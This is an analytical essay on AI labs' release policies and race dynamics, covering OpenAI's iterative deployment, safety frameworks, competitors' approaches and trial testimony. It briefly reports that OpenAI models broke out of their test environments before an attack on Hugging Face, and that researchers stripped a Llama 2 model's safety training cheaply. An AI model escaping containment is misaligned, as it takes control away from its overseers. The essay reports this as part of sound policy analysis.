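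But the conditions do not prevent a slow decline. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI starts at 8. A rival releases a model at 5, so OpenAI moves to 6. The rival, having lost its advantage in convenience, drops to 3, and OpenAI moves to 4. OpenAI has stayed above its rival each time, but its own score has halved. OpenAI's assessment of overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. Each step may also look harmless, because OpenAI compares the world with its weaker safeguards to a world that the rival has already made more dangerous.

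*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that none of its safety statements were fixed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the openness about risk management, but worried that the revision as a whole might lead companies to give a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

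Marcus's charge overstates what OpenAI did next. In 2026 it paused training and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals carried on. But his complaint about the wording is fair, because outsiders can rely less on a promise that depends on a competitor's behaviour. OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, so the clause may not survive in this form.

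### Would it have happened anyway?

OpenAI's best defence is that the race would have happened without ChatGPT, because its competitors already knew how to build language models. Google had shown its LaMDA chatbot in 2021 and let some people try a restricted version in 2022. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had described a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, and its chief executive was talking about running a limited trial in 2023. Anthropic had Claude, and Meta had released a chatbot in the summer of 2022.

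The methods for improving language models were also public. Researchers had shown in 2020 that the models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power, and DeepMind published a better way of balancing data and parameters in 2022. Nvidia had announced its next generation of AI chips eight months before ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, long before ChatGPT.

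One weakness of this defence is that OpenAI had written part of the recipe. Its researchers published the 2020 results, and much of the field followed them because of GPT-3. Alexander traces the trouble back further, to OpenAI's founding in 2015. In his account, people worried about AI had hoped that DeepMind, then the only large AI company, could proceed slowly and without hype, and OpenAI's arrival ended that hope. Someone who accepts this account can agree that ChatGPT changed little by 2022 and still hold OpenAI responsible for the race.

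ChatGPT proved that hundreds of millions of people wanted an AI chatbot. That made companies willing to spend more and to risk more embarrassment.

A rough calculation can put limits on the effect. Suppose another chatbot would have started the same boom D months later. Suppose too that AI progresses at a rate r₀ before the boom and at a faster rate r₁ during it. By starting the boom early, ChatGPT gives the field D months at the faster rate, which is worth D × (r₁ − r₀) of extra progress. Without ChatGPT, the field would need D × (r₁ − r₀) / r₁ months to catch up. That is how far every later milestone moves forward:

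months gained = D × (1 − r₀/r₁)

| Delay before another chatbot starts the boom | Boom speeds progress by 25% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 months | 2 months | 2.8 months |
| 12 months | 2.4 months | 4 months | 5.7 months |
| 24 months | 4.8 months | 8 months | 11.4 months |

The 90% column uses the acceleration that Epoch AI measured from April 2024. That figure is probably too high, because part of the acceleration came from the new training methods behind reasoning models. The other inputs are guesses. The delay could plausibly be as short as six months, because Claude was finished and several companies were experimenting, or as long as two years, because Google had a profitable search business to protect and had long been cautious.

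On these assumptions, a reasonable estimate is that ChatGPT brought later AI forward by about four months, with a range of two to eight. The figure could be close to zero if a competitor would otherwise have launched within weeks, as OpenAI's leaders feared in November 2022. It could be well over a year if the leading companies would all have kept their chatbots private. The formula also assumes that a later boom would have been as large. A less exciting first product might have drawn less money, in which case ChatGPT's effect would keep growing instead of settling at a fixed number of months.

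Even the high end is far below the twelve years by which forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence. Most of that change is better explained by people learning how fast AI was already advancing.

ChatGPT's effect on norms is harder to estimate. If Google had gone first, with a waitlist and a narrow product, other companies might have copied that approach. They might also have dropped the waitlist as soon as one of them found a hundred million customers. Complaints about hurried testing in 2025 suggest that OpenAI was soon under the same pressure it had put on Google. TIME reports that ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers Amodei had been worrying about for years, an effect that critics of the race should welcome.

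### Companies that asked to be slowed down

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were saying publicly that the pace might become too fast. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

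They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but wanted one to be possible if it became necessary.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff while the others continue. Each therefore carries on, and the result is one that none of them would have chosen. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development.

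In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems.

In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made four launches in two weeks, although all three had employees or leaders calling for a way to slow down. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on the 5th. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th, ten days before its shares began trading, as the sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI advertised the model as having beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of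 professional work at a fraction of the cost. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would act this way even if it were sincere, so the apparent hypocrisy may not be real. The launches show that agreement in principle had not yet changed release schedules. They are much weaker evidence about training, where the companies had begun to make concessions.

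On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the six-week delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that measure, the few months by which ChatGPT may have sped up the race are about equal to a leading company's whole lead over its American rivals.

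Amodei still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed slowing AI development by legally requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. The company also decides for itself when it is ready to resume. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would let them shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had not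 explained who would restrain the regulators.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz applies the charge originally made against OpenAI, that it speeds up its competitors, to Anthropic. Anthropic builds powerful models partly so that its good practices will spread to other companies, but its progress also gives those companies a reason to hurry. The race no longer depends on OpenAI, which could not end it by stopping alone.

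OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on the same day as Amodei's essay. It wrote that it was increasingly making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. It wanted shared rules so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage, and as a first step it decided to publish a commercially sensitive measure of its models' progress. OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), ten weeks after releasing GPT-4, that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year.

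## Did other developers adopt the same approach?

Most of OpenAI's main competitors came to release their models in steps, but their approaches differed. Anthropic and Google at first kept their chatbots private or nearly so, while Meta published models that it could not control once they were released. By 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave some of their strongest models to a restricted group first.

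| Developer | Who gets a new model first | Rule | Stated reason | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually the public, but cyber-defence partners for its first Mythos-class models | Responsible Scaling Policy | To raise the whole industry's standards by example | Kept Claude private until 2023, weakened its promise to pause in 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Usually the public, but a restricted group for Gemini 4 Argon | Frontier Safety Framework | To be both bold and responsible | Cautious until 2022, fast from 2023 |
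| Meta | Anyone, for models whose weights it publishes | Frontier AI Framework | Open models are safer and benefit more people | Opened its weights to almost everyone in 2023, grew more selective in 2025 |
| Mistral and DeepSeek | Anyone, for most models | Licences that let others change and share the models | To spread the technology widely | Mistral has kept some models closed since 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nobody before superintelligence, under its original plan | The founders' own plan | To avoid commercial pressure | Its chief executive warmed to gradual release in 2025 |

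### Anthropic: waiting for others to go first

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 partly to avoid setting off a race, a reason Amodei repeated on a podcast in February 2026, NDTV reported. The release of ChatGPT had removed that reason before Claude came out in March 2023. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before the launch, that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

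This rule differed from OpenAI's. A company that releases a model only when others have something similar adds little to the race, but it also teaches society little new and depends on another company to release first. Some people who spoke to Anthropic's leaders in those years came away believing that the company would always keep its best model private and release its second best. If that was ever the plan, it had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and claimed that it scored higher than GPT-4.

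Anthropic's present strategy depends on being at or near the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

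He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. How much this matters depends on whether a company slightly behind the leader could have the same influence. In October 2026 he said the strategy works only at the frontier, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. A month later he added in a footnote that it also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. The two statements are compatible, since several companies can be at the frontier at once. But the footnote weakens the case for releasing the strongest model first, because a close second could apply some of the same pressure while speeding up the field less.

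Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's first big departure from public release since 2023. The company had models of this class in February 2026 but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei told critics that by waiting, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI gave vetted customers a much shorter head start with GPT-6 Astra, which it planned to release to paying ChatGPT users within days.

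Amodei listed the delay among nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money but made AI safer. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whose own list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that Amodei's nine decisions had been expensive, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. The two lists cover different parts of Anthropic's conduct. The company has been cautious about who may use a dangerous model while building the next one as fast as its rivals.

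### The promise to pause

OpenAI followed Anthropic in adopting rules for dangerous capabilities. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024.

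Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

1. It could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and trials of this kind take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.
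2. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
3. One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the best state hackers was "currently not possible".

The first reason is also a problem for iterative deployment in general. Developers are supposed to learn from one model before they release the next, and here the study took longer than the release cycle.

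Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, it must wait until it matches them.

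Anthropic has not promised to delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Its argument about careless rivals is reasonable for a single company, but if every company makes it, nobody pauses. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already written competitors' behaviour into their own rules in 2025.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises could be trusted. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

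Anthropic used that freedom in November, when it delayed training its next model and held back general releases. It moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. It also began setting up computing systems to better protect its model weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented these steps as voluntary. They showed that the pessimists were wrong to expect Anthropic would never again make sacrifices for safety, though outsiders had still lost a promise they could hold it to, as the pessimists said.

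### Google: from small trials to fast releases

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI did. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but chose not to release a public demo because they wanted to study its safety and bias first. Google was just as careful with Meena's successor, LaMDA. After ChatGPT came out, Google's managers told worried staff that a company with billions of users risked more from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did.

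Google gave up this caution within months. In May 2023 it dropped the waitlist for Bard and extended the chatbot to more than 180 countries and territories. By 2025 critics said it was moving too fast. That March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model, and it published the model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing. Google denied the accusation.

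Google has since brought back limits for some models. In November 2025 it gave the most powerful mode of Gemini 3 to safety testers before subscribers, and in September 2026 it restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon. These limits did not slow its releases overall, and it was still releasing Gemini 4 models in November. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, a prospect Anthropic has given as a reason to slow down.

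Google changed its approach mainly because of competition. The change is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was right about safety, because a company can copy a rival's release schedule without accepting the argument for it.

### Galactica and the weights that nobody can recall

On 15 November 2022 Meta opened an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other sources. Meta offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing scientific articles. Users got it to write confident nonsense, including an encyclopedia entry on the history of bears in space, and Meta closed the demonstration after three days.

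OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two weeks later, and it also made things up. People were more forgiving, probably because OpenAI had warned them about errors and presented ChatGPT as something to talk to rather than as a scientific authority. Meta could close the Galactica demonstration quickly because the model was running on Meta's own computers. But Meta had also published the weights, and closing the website didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

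In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. In July Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including most businesses. Mistral, a French start-up, went further in September when it released its first model by posting a download link and noted that the model had no moderation mechanism.

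A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that OpenAI relies on with its hosted models. It learns about misuse only if others report it. It cannot withdraw the model, and if it publishes a corrected version, anyone, including criminals, can keep using the flawed one. The developer can still use what it learns to improve its next model, so Meta and DeepSeek release successively stronger models.

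A hypothetical example shows how being able to withdraw a model reduces expected harm. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault that nobody finds before release, and that the fault does 10 units of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after a month, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 1 = 0.5 units. If the developer publishes the weights and copies stay in use for two years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 24 = 12 units. Publishing the weights would therefore have to bring at least 11.5 units more benefit than hosting to be justified. The gap shrinks if the developer is slow to notice the fault in the hosted model, and nearly disappears if people can do the same harm with another open model.

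Open models have benefits as well as risks. Outsiders can examine an open model's internal workings, run it without sending private data to anyone, and fix its flaws. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, published a version it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Retraining can also remove refusals that protect people. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

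Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could inspect them. That argument is stronger for accidental faults, which many inspectors want to find and fix, than for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants the dangerous version will keep it. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Under the framework it had published that February, Meta would not release a model it rated as high risk, and would stop developing one it rated as critical risk. A developer of open models needs a rule like this more than OpenAI does, because its last chance to prevent harm comes before release.

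Open-weight developers such as Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta usually release models of a given ability some months after the closed companies do. This gives them an advantage, because they can learn from how people have used and misused OpenAI's models without hosting anything themselves. They learn little this way about faults peculiar to their own models, though, and the advantage would disappear if one of them took the lead.

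### The company that planned to release nothing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two partners in June 2024. They planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without releasing any products along the way. This was the clearest rejection of iterative deployment by anyone with the money to attempt the alternative. SSI had raised $3 billion by November 2025, when Sutskever discussed the plan with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

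He argued that a company in the market has to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, whereas SSI could concentrate on research and enter the market only when it was ready. SSI could also get more research out of the money it raised. Other companies raise far more, he said, but they use much of their computing power to serve customers, and they need engineers, salespeople and researchers to work on their products.

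Patel objected that he knew of no other technology that engineers had made safe mostly by thinking about it. Aircraft crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, because people used these systems, noticed the failures and corrected them. This is OpenAI's argument for learning from use. Its weak point is that it depends on engineers surviving to study the failure, as they do after an aircraft crash, and they might not survive the worst accident with a superintelligence.

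Sutskever gave a different reason for release. He said that people find an essay about powerful AI interesting, but that seeing an AI do something affects them incomparably more. He thought that even most people who work on AI cannot really imagine what is coming. Over the previous year he had therefore come to place more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". He said this might affect SSI's plans. When asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he answered "maybe" and added that long timelines could also change it.

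The change was smaller than it sounds, because he had always imagined some kind of gradual release. He thought the question was what a company should release first. He also doubted that a superintelligence would come as a finished product, and compared it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the job. If he is right, some learning has to happen after deployment, and tests before release would be less informative because the system would keep changing as it worked.

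His argument supports showing people powerful AI more than selling it to them. The Decoder summarised him as conceding that gradual release might be needed to show society how powerful AI is and so prompt regulation. Live demonstrations to legislators and journalists might partly achieve this, though people tend to trust their own experience more than a company's demonstration.

### Agreement for different reasons

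The developers' agreement is weaker evidence for OpenAI's doctrine than it looks. Google was protecting its business, and Anthropic released Claude after other developers had caught up. These companies also hire one another's staff and read one another's safety frameworks, so they did not reach their policies independently. Sutskever's change of mind is stronger evidence, because he had planned his company around the opposite view and had no product to defend. But he had helped to build OpenAI, and although he changed his view of what the public needs to see, he did not say that OpenAI's releases had made its models safer.

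Restricting who gets a model first is a clearer example of the companies learning from experience. OpenAI and Anthropic both began doing this because of hacking risks, after their own tests showed that their models had become dangerous. Both wanted defenders to have the models before attackers did.

Open-weight developers limit how long such a head start can last, because Anthropic can't control when they release models with similar abilities. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models and about four months after it made them generally available.

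## Was it a safety strategy or a commercial rationale?

OpenAI can both learn about a model's dangers and earn money by releasing it, so a launch that does both reveals little about which aim the company put first. Better evidence comes from cases where the aims conflicted, such as when a safety check threatened to delay a launch or a cautious choice would have sent customers to a rival. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

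| | If safety came first | If business came first |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | OpenAI launches when its safeguards are ready, even if rivals get ahead | OpenAI launches to beat a rival or meet its own schedule |
| Disclosure | Overseers hear about launches in advance, and the public hears bad news promptly | Overseers hear late, and the public hears mostly what the law requires or what helps sales |
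| Safety resources | They grow with the models, even when chips are scarce | They are the first thing to shrink when chips are scarce |
| Lost revenue | OpenAI gives up income for protections that customers would not notice | OpenAI gives up income only when a fault would also hurt the product or the company's reputation |

Steven Adler, who ran product safety at OpenAI and left in 2024, suggested a third explanation in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a May 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He suspected that at least some of OpenAI's leaders wanted to be more careful but were caught in the prisoner's dilemma of the AI race. A company in this dilemma would act much like one that put business first, except that it should welcome rules that also applied to its competitors.

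How much an event should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose a safety-first company would have had a 60% chance of launching ChatGPT, and a business-first company a 90% chance. Someone who started at even odds should then give the business explanation a probability of 90 / (90 + 60), or 60%. Now suppose executives refuse a safety request because of the launch date, and the chance of that is 10% at a safety-first company and 50% at a business-first one. Starting again from even odds, the probability of the business explanation rises to 50 / (50 + 10), or about 83%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an email about a deadline can be better evidence of a company's motives than the launch of ChatGPT.

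### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded they needed billions of dollars for computing power, so they created a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investment. They capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. They warned investors in the legal documents that the company's mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

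The creation of the capped-profit company does little to show which explanation is right, because a laboratory that wanted to study the strongest models for safety's sake would also have needed the chips. But it did change OpenAI's incentives. Once sales helped pay for research, every delayed launch cost OpenAI money that it wanted for its next model.

Adler saw OpenAI's culture shift toward products. When he joined in December 2020, new staff were told that OpenAI was a research lab that also had a product business. About halfway through his time there, a speaker opened a safety retreat by describing it as a product company that was also a research lab. Adler asked how many of the 60 or 70 people in the room had worked at OpenAI before it sold anything, and about four had. Rapid hiring would have changed the culture in much the same way whatever the leaders wanted, so this too is weak evidence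 about their motives.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The new structure has no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, but only after OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to end that control. Adler and 11 other former employees had filed a court brief opposing the plan. He argued that nobody would have had a reason to remove the nonprofit's control if it placed no limits on the business. This is a good argument, and it makes the abandoned plan better evidence for the business explanation than the final structure is.

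In *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, critics of the restructuring object that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline in OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. The critics see the timing as closer to public relations than to good governance. But Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had left OpenAI years earlier, and the company could have found a more compliant director if it had wanted one, though he has only one vote.

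### Launches the overseers missed

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. At the 2026 trial, former staff and directors testified about several releases. Toner repeated her account that the board had not known of ChatGPT's launch in advance and added that she was used to the board not being told about things, Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. She was at first a co-plaintiff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Toner had no such ties to Musk, but she had voted to fire Altman in 2023.

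Commercial haste could explain why OpenAI left its board out of the ChatGPT launch. So could a chief executive's dislike of oversight, whatever his aims, or a belief among leaders that a research preview of an older model was too minor to mention. OpenAI's staff did expect little interest in ChatGPT. Adler said OpenAI did not use GPT-4 for the chatbot because the company did not consider the model's safeguards ready, which supports the safety explanation. He found it harder to explain why OpenAI had launched ChatGPT at all, and so quickly.

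OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review models before launch. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She thought the risk was small but the precedent important. She also rated OpenAI's approach to safety above that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Because Microsoft deployed the model, the episode is better evidence that a commercial partner can weaken a safety rule than it is of OpenAI's motives.

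The other episode bears more directly on OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyers made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Altman knew his statement was false, it is hard to reconcile with putting safety first, but an outsider could not tell a lie from an honest mistake about the legal advice.

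Tasha McCauley, who also voted to fire Altman, told the court that directors had "real doubts" about trusting what he told them. The accounts of Toner, Zilis, McCauley and Murati support one another, but they mostly concern Altman's candour, so they should not count as four separate findings about release policy. Murati also said she had wanted Altman back as chief executive because she feared the company would fall apart without him. The safety board seems to have improved. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's view that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

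Part of OpenAI's defence concerned Musk himself. Altman testified that the founders did not want any single person to control AGI and that Musk had not been a good fit for the company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer suggested Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI shares that risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

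These replies weaken Musk's standing as a critic but do little to answer Toner or Campbell. The verdict settled Musk's legal claims but did not settle why OpenAI released its models when it did. OpenAI has a better answer to the former directors. A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for the company concluded in 2024 that the board acted because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

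### Chips, teams and deadlines

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share.

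The pledge was also becoming easier to keep, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power while OpenAI's total capacity grew about 3.1-fold a year. An amount equal to 20% of capacity in 2023 would have been about 6.5% a year later and 2% after two years. A company that put safety first should have managed that, so the broken promise is fairly strong evidence for the business explanation. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI had not published its own figures and because the four-year period had barely begun when Leike left. Altman agreed with Leike at the time that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. Adler, who worked elsewhere in the company, said he took Leike at his word.

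OpenAI closed Leike's team soon after he left. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the company has dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years, most recently Preparedness, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Campbell told the court that OpenAI had closed her own team, which studied the risks of AGI, and that she then left because she saw no other job there that would let her continue that work. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI needed huge amounts of computing power but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

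Counting closed teams is a crude way to measure effort, because a company can move the same people and tasks elsewhere, and OpenAI still had heads of safety in 2026. Staff numbers or computing budgets would be more informative, but few such figures are available. In 2022, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that it had about 100 people working on making models more capable, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, which put about a fifth of them on alignment. OpenAI has not published a comparable count since, so outsiders cannot tell whether that share has risen or fallen.

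The most telling evidence about deadlines comes from emails seen by the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a short version of the Times report, says the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

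Here the two aims clearly conflicted, and the executives gave the schedule as their reason. The account comes from unhappy employees, and Business Standard's version includes no reply from OpenAI. But the newspaper saw the messages, and the models later broke out of their test environments. The emails, together with the complaints about shortened testing in 2024 and 2025, are strong evidence that launch dates often took priority over safety work before the attack.

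### The people who made the argument first

By March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT, OpenAI had published a post arguing for learning from use. Eight people wrote it, including Miles Brundage, Adler and Leike, who all later left and criticised the company. In the post, OpenAI promised to fund safety and policy research even when it conflicted with commercial usefulness.

Later resignations over safety among the authors make the argument hard to dismiss as marketing, since they were probably sincere when they wrote it. But they did not control the launch schedule, and OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so the argument was already useful to the business. OpenAI had been cautious earlier, with GPT-2 in February 2019, when it had no product to sell.

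Adler's own experience supports both sides. In 2025 he still said that developers learn things they need to know by deploying models, but that some systems would be irresponsible to deploy even so. When he joined OpenAI, six months after it began selling access to GPT-3, the company had no content policy and its filter for harmful text was very inaccurate. By then a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. As Adler understood it, they thought OpenAI had started selling AI before it was ready to control how people used it, though they did not object to selling AI as such. He cautioned that he had heard this second-hand.

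Hilton defended OpenAI's motives a few months before ChatGPT's release. He thought its leaders understood and cared about the danger that AI could destroy humanity, although other considerations also influenced them. He believed the company released models both to earn revenue and to learn about safety. He saw its dispute with critics as largely about facts. OpenAI's leaders expected a slower takeoff than the critics did, were more hopeful about solving alignment and worried more about malicious people getting AGI.

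His defence was fairly modest. He thought OpenAI should do more alignment research and, if forced to choose, would probably have had it slow down. Altman and Murati had read his draft, which is a reason to discount his praise a little. But his admission about revenue is more credible because they had read the draft and neither stopped him from publishing it.

### An oil company's promise

The best-known sceptical reading of OpenAI's doctrine is Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published in 2023 in response to *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Alexander asks readers to imagine an excellent statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. The company has consulted the leading environmentalists, calls preventing climate change its core value and promises to follow their advice once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched at first, then wonder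 why the company places the threat in the future, who will decide that it has arrived, and whether the company plans to keep pumping oil until then. Alexander reacted the same way to OpenAI, which had promised great caution later without apologising for its past conduct or planning to change its current conduct.

He acknowledged that the comparison was unfair in one respect. Any extra warming does harm, whereas AI may do little harm until it reaches some dangerous level, so a company could reasonably move fast at first and slow down later. He replied that even harmless chatbots shorten the time left to prepare for dangerous AI. In his analogy, the oil company invents a "super-oil" that will flood the world's cities by 2031, while environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready only in 2045.

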